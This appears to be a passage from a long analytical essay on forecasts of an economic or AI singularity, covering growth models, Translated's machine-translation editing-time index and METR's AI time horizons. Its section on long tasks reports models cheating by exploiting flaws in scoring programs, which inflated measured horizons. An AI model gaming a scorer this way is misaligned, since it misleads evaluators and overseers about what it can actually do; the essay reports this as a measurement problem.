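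Growth may also be linear. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, or output for given amounts of labour and capital, rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. The yearly amount has increased only occasionally, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) adds that this pattern gives useful long-term forecasts and the exponential one does not. If productivity goes from 100 to 101 to 102, its percentage growth slowly falls, and no singularity follows. But output also depends on labour and capital. The model also needed three increases in the yearly amount to fit the past, so it can hardly rule out another.

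| Forecast | Curve | Data | Date | Author's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Hyperbola that slows as incomes rise | Population, 1 million BC to 1990 | None | An explanation of past growth |
| Johansen and Sornette | Power law | Population and US share prices | 2067 to 2078 | Too uncertain to rely on |
| Johansen and Sornette | Power law with waves | Population, output and share prices | 2052 ± 10 | A change of regime, perhaps already begun |
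| Hanson | Hyperbola | Output, 2 million BC to 2000 | 2004 | Rejected for its poor fit |
| Hanson | Blended exponentials | The same | No infinity; a new mode perhaps within a century | Output doubling in weeks |
| Roodman | Hyperbola with random shocks | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Median 2047 | The economy is less stable than it looks |
| Roodman | The same | Population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Median 2175 | The model suits population less well |
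| Philippon | Straight lines with occasional steps | Productivity | None | Productivity rises by steady amounts, living standards by ever larger ones |

Roodman also applied his model to income per head, and the median date it gave for the explosion was before 6600 BCE. He had warned that the model was less suited to a ratio of two quantities. Still, income per head is what most people mean by economic progress, and this model cannot reproduce its history.

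### Output figures made from population figures

Nobody recorded world output before modern times. There have been only two serious attempts to estimate it over the long run, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), background research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The economic historian Angus Maddison made one his life's work, and his successors have continued it. The economist Brad DeLong produced the other, which Hanson used, as did Johansen and Sornette.

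DeLong (1998) took population from Kremer and income per head since 1820 from Maddison. For earlier dates he calculated income per head from population growth, using the relation between the two from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, when one extra percentage point of population growth went with 1,165 dollars of extra income. Roodman objects that people were escaping the Malthusian limit in that period, so the relation may not hold for the millennia when they were subject to it. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per head rises from 404 to 494 dollars in DeLong's estimates but falls from 467 to 453 in Maddison's later ones.

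The early output figures therefore largely reflect population, so their acceleration isn't independent evidence that population growth accelerated. DeLong also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this out because products also improved before 1800, and nobody can say by how much. Adjusting only the last two centuries makes the curve bend more.

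Roodman's own series has similar problems. He sets income at 400 dollars in 10,000 BCE and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income falling after the Black Death, even though European survivors probably became richer. The prehistoric figures are weaker still. Hanson dismissed three of them as "forty year old speculations" and substituted newer ones, including a population of half a million some 750,000 years ago. Roodman checked the source of that figure and found that the area and population density it gives multiply to 9.65 million.

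The population estimates agree fairly well, but largely because later authors copied and adjusted earlier ones. A passage from DeLong's work on the Equitable Growth site makes the same point, that agreement doesn't make the estimates correct.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who commented on Roodman's drafts, made the broadest criticism in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the figures for most of history are too unreliable to show continuous acceleration, and that a few separate revolutions, such as those in farming and industry, could explain the record equally well.

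Roodman's paper contains a partial answer. When he divided the old figures by a factor that reaches 2.7 for the earliest, the median moved only to 2050, and when he multiplied them by it, only to 2043. Large errors that all run in the same direction can therefore leave the date little changed, but the test doesn't show what would happen if the method of reconstruction had created the pattern. Switching to DeLong's series tests that better and moves the median for data up to 2000 from 2031 to 2022.

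Including the few prehistoric points moves the median date only from 2047 to 2041. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 then moves it to 2060, so the choice of interval for the best data affects the date more than including the worst data does. The early points have a much larger effect on the estimated chance that humanity would never take off. That chance is 98% in the version that starts a million years ago with yearly modern data, and less than one in a billion in the preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BCE.

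### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus avoided the ancient data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021, he asked what modern statistics should show if computers were about to make growth explode. Kendiukhov (2020) points out in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean a large acceleration of growth and does not ask whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date.

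Whether cheaper computing makes growth accelerate depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, such as labour. If they replace labour easily, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that capital takes a growing share of income. In the extreme case, output is proportional to capital, savings buy more capital, and each dollar buys more computing every year, so the growth rate keeps rising. If computers replace labour poorly, the parts of the economy that still need people limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

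Nordhaus derived seven tests from this. The first is that people should spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest. The other six concern production. Productivity should grow faster and faster, and so should wages, because workers become scarce compared with machines. Capital should take a rising share of income and grow faster than output. Its price should fall at an increasing rate, and information technology should make up more and more of it. By his count two tests passed, those for capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, but both shares were rising so slowly that he put a singularity roughly a century or more away.

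More recent American figures strengthen the two passes without clearly reversing the failures:

- **Capital's share of income.** Labour's share in non-farm business fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, so the share left for capital rose.
- **Information technology.** Information-processing equipment and software made up only about 4% of US output in the first half of 2025, but the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in them accounted for 92% of its growth. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about 725 billion dollars for 2026, up 77% in a year.
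- **Productivity.** Output per hour grew by between 2% and 3% in 2025. That is better than in the 2010s but no better than in the boom around 2000.
- **Wages.** Hourly pay rose by only about 1% after inflation in 2025.
- **Price of capital goods.** Memory chips became much more expensive from late 2025 as data centres bought them up, the opposite of an ever-faster fall.

A rising capital share is the least convincing of the passed tests, because weaker unions or less competition between firms can also cause it. The conclusion would change if productivity and real wages accelerated for several years while information technology continued to gain share. A boom in data centre construction alone would not be enough, because it adds to output while it lasts, whether or not the data centres later earn back their cost.

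### When cheaper computing changes the economy

The Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), worked out a simpler form of the demand test in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He took Kurzweil's price curve as given and asked how it would affect the rest of the economy. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which its use rises when its price falls by 1%.

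If the elasticity is e, each halving of the price multiplies use by 2^e and spending by 2^(e − 1). Suppose that computing makes up 4% of the economy and its price halves ten times, to about a thousandth of its original level. With an elasticity of 1.2, computing's share rises to 16%. With 0.8, it falls to 1%, and computing becomes almost free and economically unimportant, however impressive the machines are. With exactly 1, it stays at 4%. Quiggin called this last case a knife-edge, because growth can continue at its usual rate of about 3% only if the elasticity is very close to 1.

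Above 1, digital methods take over one activity after another, and each then begins to improve as fast as computing does. John Q's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. A few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic forecasts worthless, even without a singularity. Below 1, growth depends increasingly on the sectors that computers don't improve. *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) pointed out that the average American spent more time in the car on basic errands than a generation earlier.

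He also suggested that the elasticity might stay near 1 because most problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, one of Thorstad's examples of a field where exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains. In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be "a bit greater than one, but not a lot".

Quiggin (2026) reissued the review in November 2026, under the title *The singularity and the knife-edge*, and applied it to tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. He now says that information technology's share of the economy has been broadly constant for decades. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, he thinks it may transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely as they are. In that case, he expects most of the money invested in giant data centres to be lost. He finds the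 second outcome a bit more plausible, citing a chart on which spending on tokens has levelled off, but says no one can be sure.

Other figures from 2026 suggest the opposite. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion in 2025 to more than $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times, while the price of a given level of AI performance kept falling. But revenue alone doesn't measure the elasticity, because customers were also buying better models that could do new kinds of work. To separate the two effects, economists would have to track spending on a model whose abilities stay the same while its price falls.

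## The forecast from the time it takes to edit machine translation

In December 2022 Translated, a company in Rome that sells human and machine translation, announced that it was measuring machine translation by the time professional translators need to correct it. This measures how well a machine does a person's job more directly than the price of computing or world output does. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* reported that the time had fallen steadily since 2014. If the trend continued, a machine's translation would within several years take no longer to check than a good colleague's. The company called this "the point of singularity".

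The forecast had good evidence that editing time was falling, much less evidence that it would reach the human level, and very little evidence that a machine at that level would be generally intelligent.

### Two billion corrections

The index, called Time to Edit, is the number of seconds a translator spends on a passage divided by the number of words in the original. If the translator puzzles over a one-character mistake for a minute, Time to Edit includes that minute, but the mistake barely affects most automatic scores because they measure how much the machine's version differs from a correct one.

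The company collected more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers doing paid work to normal deadlines in Matecat, its translation program. According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), the average editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023. The human level is 1 second per word, the time a top professional takes to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

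A sample this large leaves almost no random error, so the main doubts are about which sentences the company counted. It kept only translations into six major European languages. It left out jobs for large customers, where its machines did better than average, and sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word. It also left out sentences that translators did not change, which understates the machines' progress. Suppose half of all sentences need no change and take 1 second per word to check, and the rest take 2 seconds per word. The true average is 1.5 seconds, but the index gives 2. As machines improve, more sentences need no change and drop out of the index. Leaving these sentences out also makes the index hard to compare with the human level, which describes text that needs no changes.

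Matecat and its users also changed over these years. Translated considers the effect negligible, because checking a perfect translation takes as long as it did before and the finished work contains about as many errors. These checks are sensible but rest on the company's own figures. A fall of 43% is hard to explain without better machine translation.

### A straight line and a floor

If the two published averages, 3.5 seconds and 2 seconds, describe the middle of 2015 and the end of 2022 respectively, editing time fell by 0.2 seconds a year. At that rate, it would reach 1 second at the end of 2027. Translated's press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, gives "about six years", or late 2028, probably because the company fitted all its data and not just the end points.

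The date also depends on how the company defines the human level. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on ModernMT's product blog, compares the machine's output with colleagues' work that "may or may not require editing". If checking such work takes 1.3 seconds per word, the trend line reaches the human level in mid-2026.

The straight line reaches zero at the end of 2032 and is negative afterwards. Even a perfect translation takes time to read, so editing time has to start falling more slowly before it reaches zero. The table compares the line with curves that flatten towards a minimum editing time, with the gap to that minimum shrinking by a constant percentage each year. All of them pass through both published values.

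| Curve | Seconds per word at the end of 2026 | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.2 | End of 2027 |
| Flattens towards 0 | 1.5 | Spring 2032 |
| Flattens towards 0.5 | 1.5 | Late 2034 |
| Flattens towards 0.9 | 1.6 | Late 2043 |
| Flattens towards 1 | 1.6 | Never |

The last row is a realistic case. If an editor needs 1 second to read a word in context and find nothing wrong, editing time can't fall below the human level, and it can approach that level without ever reaching it.

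The company's best argument for the line is that its data followed a "surprisingly linear trend". But in spring 2019, halfway through the period, the flattening curves are only 0.1 to 0.17 seconds below the line. Around that time translators were moving from Google's engine to the company's own, ModernMT, and that change could easily have shifted the average by that much.

Translated suggests that the trend is straight because each further step takes exponentially more resources than the one before, while the resources available have also grown exponentially. Computing power doubled every two years, and training algorithms became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2019. *The path to signularity is not linear*, from Logrus Global, another language company, starts from the same growing need for resources but concludes that progress must slow and may never reach the human level. In Logrus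 Global's own test, a small model scored 0.49 on a translation scale that ends at 1, and a vastly larger one scored 0.60. The two companies disagree about whether resources will keep growing exponentially, which translation data can't settle. Logrus Global admits that many curves would fit Translated's graph, yet calls it certain that the correct one flattens.

### The forecast after 2022

Marco Trombetti, Translated's chief executive, kept to the original timing. He told a committee of the Italian parliament that within the decade hardly any of his translators would be able to improve on a machine's work in the main languages (Trombetti, 2023, *Testo dell'intervento di Marco Trombetti*).

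A year later he brought the date forward. In *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024), Translated expected to reach "language singularity" in 2025 with a new version of Lara. Sold reports in *Translator aims for singularity* that Trombetti also promised a speed of one second per word for 2025. In February, Translated (2025) still expected to get there by December.

The company does not appear to have announced that it did. At the end of the year, Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025) advertised a talk by Trombetti on topics including why recent improvements were slowing even as models grew larger and more expensive. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) claims the largest jump in quality between versions of Lara but gives no editing time. A new figure would be useful because the straight line predicts 1.2 seconds per word by the end of 2026,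 while the flattening curves predict 1.5 or 1.6.

Translated's newer publications count errors instead of measuring editing time. Sold reports that errors fell from 11 to 2.5 per thousand words in one year, compared with 4.6 for an average translator and 1 for a perfect one. A straight line through 11 and 2.5 reaches the perfect translator's rate about nine weeks later and zero errors in less than four months. The company's two indexes, extended in the same way, therefore give dates years apart.

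The error counts don't continue the earlier record either. In 2022 the company still found about 10 errors per thousand words after a top translator had corrected the machine translation, more than twice the rate it now reports for an average translator. The type of text may explain the difference, since Lara Translate's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* tested translations of chats, reviews and product descriptions.

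Outside evaluations suggest that machines translate ordinary text almost as well as people do. The largest annual evaluation concluded in 2024 that "MT is not solved yet", according to the University of Edinburgh. But a 2025 comparison of 46 systems by the consultancy Intento found almost no gap between machines and human translators in most of the language pairs it tested. *Are you ready for the translation singularity*, a blog post by a seller of translation software, reports this result and adds that machines still do worse in Ukrainian, in specialised fields such as law and medicine, and in literature. Translated's forecast for everyday texts in major languages may therefore be about right, even if editing time never falls to one second.

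### From translation to general intelligence

Translated chose language because it considers language "by far the most complex problem we have in AI", one that requires an accurate model of reality. Lara, for example, has to use context to tell whether "earth" means the planet, farmland or the clay of a tennis court. The company says in its press release that many AI researchers regard solving translation as equivalent to building artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn any intellectual task a person can. ModernMT calls problems this hard "AI-complete".

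The argument has some force. People write about everything, so a perfect translator would need to understand everything. Researchers also first developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation. Trombetti told TNW, more modestly, that machine translation is a good predictor of what comes next in AI, and that claim has held up fairly well.

But the argument requires perfect translation of any text, while Time to Edit is an average over ordinary jobs. Many sentences in a manual or a hotel listing require little understanding, so the average could reach the human level while the machine still fails on contracts and poems. Trombetti told TNW that his forecast covered the top ten languages "in a context of average complexity", and that machines might never reach the human level for some rare languages and subjects.

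Translated's later results also suggest that translation quality is a poor measure of general intelligence. In its blind tests, Lara 3, a specialised translation system, slightly outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which can also write programs and solve mathematical problems. Translated's *The Age of Experience in AI* (2026) now argues that AI has to move past language models and learn from the physical world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mastering language would be enough.

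### The company's interest and the headlines

Translated sells the machine translation whose progress it was measuring. Translated (2022) predicted that singularity in translation would increase demand for professional translation tenfold and for machine translation at least a hundredfold. ModernMT credited the trend to the "superior architecture" of its own product. Trombetti also ran a fund that had invested in 64 AI companies.

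The translation company that collected the data also chose the index, the sample, the human level and the word "singularity". It had an interest in the result and would have had little reason to publicise an index that had stalled. This doesn't make the data false, and few organisations other than a large translation company could have collected them.

Sceptics can also choose a convenient index. West Texas A&M University's *Science Questions with Surprising Answers* (2013) argues that progress is not exponential because the height of the world's tallest building has risen roughly in a straight line and the air speed record had stood for 37 years. Both facts are poor evidence about computers, because customers have paid for faster chips every year but have shown little interest in faster aeroplanes.

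Translated also used "singularity" for two different events. Its press release calls the crossing "the singularity in translation", but another version of the announcement, from Translated (2022), defines singularity as the point at which AI equals human intelligence. Most headlines used the larger meaning:

- Proto Thema's *Humanity may reach singularity within just 7 years trend shows* (2023) dropped both translation and the limit to major languages. A version on a chess forum was called *Humanity may reach singularity within just 6 years*.
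- PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* added a prediction that the company had not made. Trombetti's company says machines will never replace humans. The article itself doubts that progress in language models can predict a singularity.
- OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) still gave the two-second average from 2022 as the current one. Seven years from January 2023 and four years from March 2026 both end in early 2030, so the countdown had become shorter without any new data.

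The trade publication MultiLingual described the same findings more carefully in *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, without promising a singularity.

### Five measures and a Tuesday

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen published a parody of such forecasts, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, which is more open about its choice of index than many serious ones. Pedersen collected five measures:

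- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code that the AI assistant Copilot writes
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI

Pedersen fitted the hyperbola x = k/(T − t) + c to each measure and tried many values of T, the date of infinity. The fit is best at some finite T if the data curve towards infinity, but it keeps improving as T moves further away if the data lie on a straight line, because a short piece of a hyperbola far from T is almost straight. Translated's editing times also follow a straight line, so they would produce no date under this test either. The company's forecast date comes only from the human level that it set.

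Only the papers gave a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034, and Pedersen added a countdown with millisecond precision. A straight line fitted the exam scores, the text per dollar and the release intervals better. Copilot's share had only two data points, which a hyperbola of this kind can always fit perfectly, so it provides no evidence of curvature. Because the date depended only on the papers, it did not change when Pedersen corrected three exam scores after a reader found mistakes in them.

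Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The data support the claim about excitement better than the claim about machines. Exam scores can't exceed 100%, so they could never have curved towards infinity. Pedersen also took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting a line to it, so the straight line represents exponential growth.

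## Forecasts from the length of tasks that AI systems complete

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the "time horizon", which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Unlike exam scores, the measure has no maximum. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

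Investors, AI companies and campaigners soon adopted METR's chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* said it might be only a slight exaggeration to claim that the chart was holding up the global stock market. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

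Forecasts that extend the chart by a few months have been fairly accurate, and those that failed more often predicted too little progress than too much. But any forecast of a date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends on an assumption about the curve that no measurement so far can test.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's task set of early 2026 contained 228 tasks, mostly in software. They range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. AI systems get the same instructions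 and attempt each task several times, and a program scores the results regardless of how long the AI took.

METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α rises with the system's ability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The S-curve is over task length, not calendar time, so it gives no evidence about whether progress will level off. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The method works only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty for machines. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds.

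METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original task set but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Going from 50% to 80% success means going from even odds to odds of 4 to 1. The two horizons imply that β is about 0.4, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds by 1.5, and reaching 4 to 1 takes 3.4 halvings. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds, but that is too far to trust the curve.

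A forecaster who requires 80% reliability gets a later date from the same data. If the 80% and 50% horizons both double every 131 days, the delay is about fifteen months. But the ratio between the two horizons can change. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, so Opus 4.5 had improved mainly on longer tasks.

A system with a 50% horizon of five hours is closer to one that nearly always solves half of the five-hour tasks and nearly always fails the rest than to one that has an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated attempts at one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

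### How the choice of years moves the date

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a larger task set, gives three doubling times based on largely the same record: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. After new models appeared in February, Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, estimated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the latest six months alone.

METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long, so reaching it would take about five doublings. The table extrapolates from the Opus 4.5 figure at each of the four rates.

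| Years used | Doubling time | Horizon in early September 2026 | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest six months | 45.5 days | about 400 hours | July 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours | July 2028 |

These forecasts can already be compared with a result. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and METR updated its chart on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The forecast based on the rate since 2024 came closest, while the one based on the six-month rate was ten times too high. The full record, which a cautious forecaster might have preferred for its length,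 gave about a third of the reported horizon. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again.

A short window reveals a real change of pace sooner, but it gives a few uncertain measurements more influence. The six-month estimate included Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real.

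The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Given that range, even if the horizon doubles exactly every 131 days, it could reach a working month anytime from April 2027 to January 2028.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. On the old task set, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Those figures give a forecast of March 2028 instead of September 2027. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

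According to Faisal, the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to a working month in April 2027. Earlier in the year, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* had extrapolated the chart and forecast week-long tasks by late 2026 and month-long tasks by mid-2027. The forecast for week-long tasks came true on time.

Several more cautious forecasts were too low. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her own software forecasts, she already found them much too conservative. For tasks that models have to solve without writing out their reasoning, another team's median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the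 decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, although the estimate is imprecise because the model solves so many of the tasks.

The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed much of the recent pace to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That spending can't keep growing so fast once it makes up a large share of all computing costs. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase per year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

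### Curves that make the horizon infinite

All the dates above assume exponential growth. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, as in Solomonoff's forecast, the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. The next table starts from 320 minutes in November 2025 and assumes that the first doubling takes 131 days. Its second column extends each curve back to a horizon of two seconds. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives that figure for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019.

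| Each doubling is shorter by | Two-second horizon | Horizon in early September 2026 | Working month | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Early 2021 | 24 hours | September 2027 | Never |
| 5% | Late 2018 | 25 hours | July 2027 | Early 2033 |
| 10% | Early 2015 | 26 hours | May 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 15% | Late 2007 | 28 hours | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

By September 2026 the four curves differ by only four hours, far less than METR's margin of error for a single model. They reach month-long tasks within six months of one another. Yet one curve becomes infinite in spring 2028 and another never does. Correct forecasts for 2026 and 2027 would therefore be very little evidence about when task length becomes infinite, if it ever does.

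Past data help somewhat more, since only the 5% curve among the three accelerating ones fits GPT-2's date. This only weakly supports 2033, because two straight lines on a logarithmic chart, with a bend around 2024, would also fit and would never become infinite.

The best-known use of such a curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of that year. In one of the supporting forecast's growth curves, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

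The forecasters had a reason to expect acceleration. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the step from one year to two may require fewer new skills than the step from one week to two. And if an AI system ever becomes as good as people at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite by definition. An infinite time horizon is therefore possible, unlike an infinite population, but it would mean that task length no longer limits the system, not that the system is infinitely intelligent. This reasoning doesn't establish whether each doubling takes 5% or 15% less time than the one before, or when the doublings start to speed up.

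In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the forecast. He objected that the authors had little evidence for the accelerating curve, that the curve fitted METR's earlier data badly, and that the forecast date hardly depended on how capable AI systems were at the start. The table supports his second objection, since the 10% curve misses GPT-2 by four years.

His point about the starting level is just as easy to check. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one is 10% shorter. If AI systems start out able to handle 15-minute tasks, they reach tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 32 months. If they start with one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter, they need nearly ten more doublings but get there only seven months later. If every doubling took 131 days, the delay would be three and a half years. The forecast date therefore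 depends mostly on the assumed curve, not on what the systems can do at the start.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the accelerating curve as a judgement about long horizons. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

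Kokotajlo's group also checked the scenario against events. Early in 2026 it judged that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and it later raised this to about 75%. If the pace since April 2025 had stayed at 65%, the programming milestone would move from March 2027 to about March 2028; at 75%, it would move to late 2027. Like Kurzweil, the group assessed its own forecasts, but it reported that progress had been slower than it predicted. An error of a quarter to a third after one year is reasonably good, although the boldest claims in *AI 2027* concern later years.

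By November 2026 two commentators had reached opposite conclusions about the scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that events were several months ahead of it. He cited a METR study which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the study's range for this speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

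Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, thought the *AI 2027* scenario was far too fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looked at how well AI systems do real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found horizons much shorter than those in the scenario or in extrapolations of METR's chart. He says the gap is growing. Naam and METR are measuring different things, and models can improve quickly on well-defined tests while remaining unreliable at ordinary work.

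### Benchmark tasks and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison between METR's chart and everyday research. The company estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

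A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the October level is about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for Astra. On these figures, the horizon would reach a working month in 2029 instead of spring 2027. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is based on only two rates, and the March value lies below the range of tasks measured. Naam argues that the gap is widening because the 80% horizon, he says, grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied.

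Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. The time a task takes a human predicts AI success much less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two attempts to use it elsewhere, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of paid work, and both found only a weak relation.

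A program can check the results of most of METR's tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this type. For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

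These results weaken the inference from time horizons to a singularity. In *AI 2027*, the decisive change comes when AI systems can do AI research on their own. That research includes choosing what to investigate, and a long time horizon on checkable programming tasks is only indirect evidence that a system can make those choices well.

### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

The index becomes less reliable as models improve, because METR needs tasks that the best models fail. Its January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five. The engineers it timed had at most eight hours per attempt, according to emptysqua.re. METR averages only the successful attempts, so the average leaves out anyone who needed more time. The hardest tasks may therefore take people longer than METR recorded, in which case the models' time horizons are also longer than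 METR estimated.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, which was at the upper end of what these tasks could measure. The November set adds much longer tasks, but their lengths are again largely estimates.

Cheating can matter even more than the shortage of long tasks. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest, almost as many as separated Opus 4.5 from a horizon of one working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule alone moves a forecast by about seventeen months. METR did not regard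 these figures as robust.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain the faster trend of those years.

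Nguyen and Fithian's other results mostly remove that suspicion. They estimated each system's ability from which tasks it solved, without converting the result into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's original points. The steady rise in ability seems real, but how it translates into hours is uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours may again be unusually similar or dissimilar in difficulty, and a forecast of month-long tasks falls entirely in that unmeasured range.

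### Forecasts that AI progress will level off

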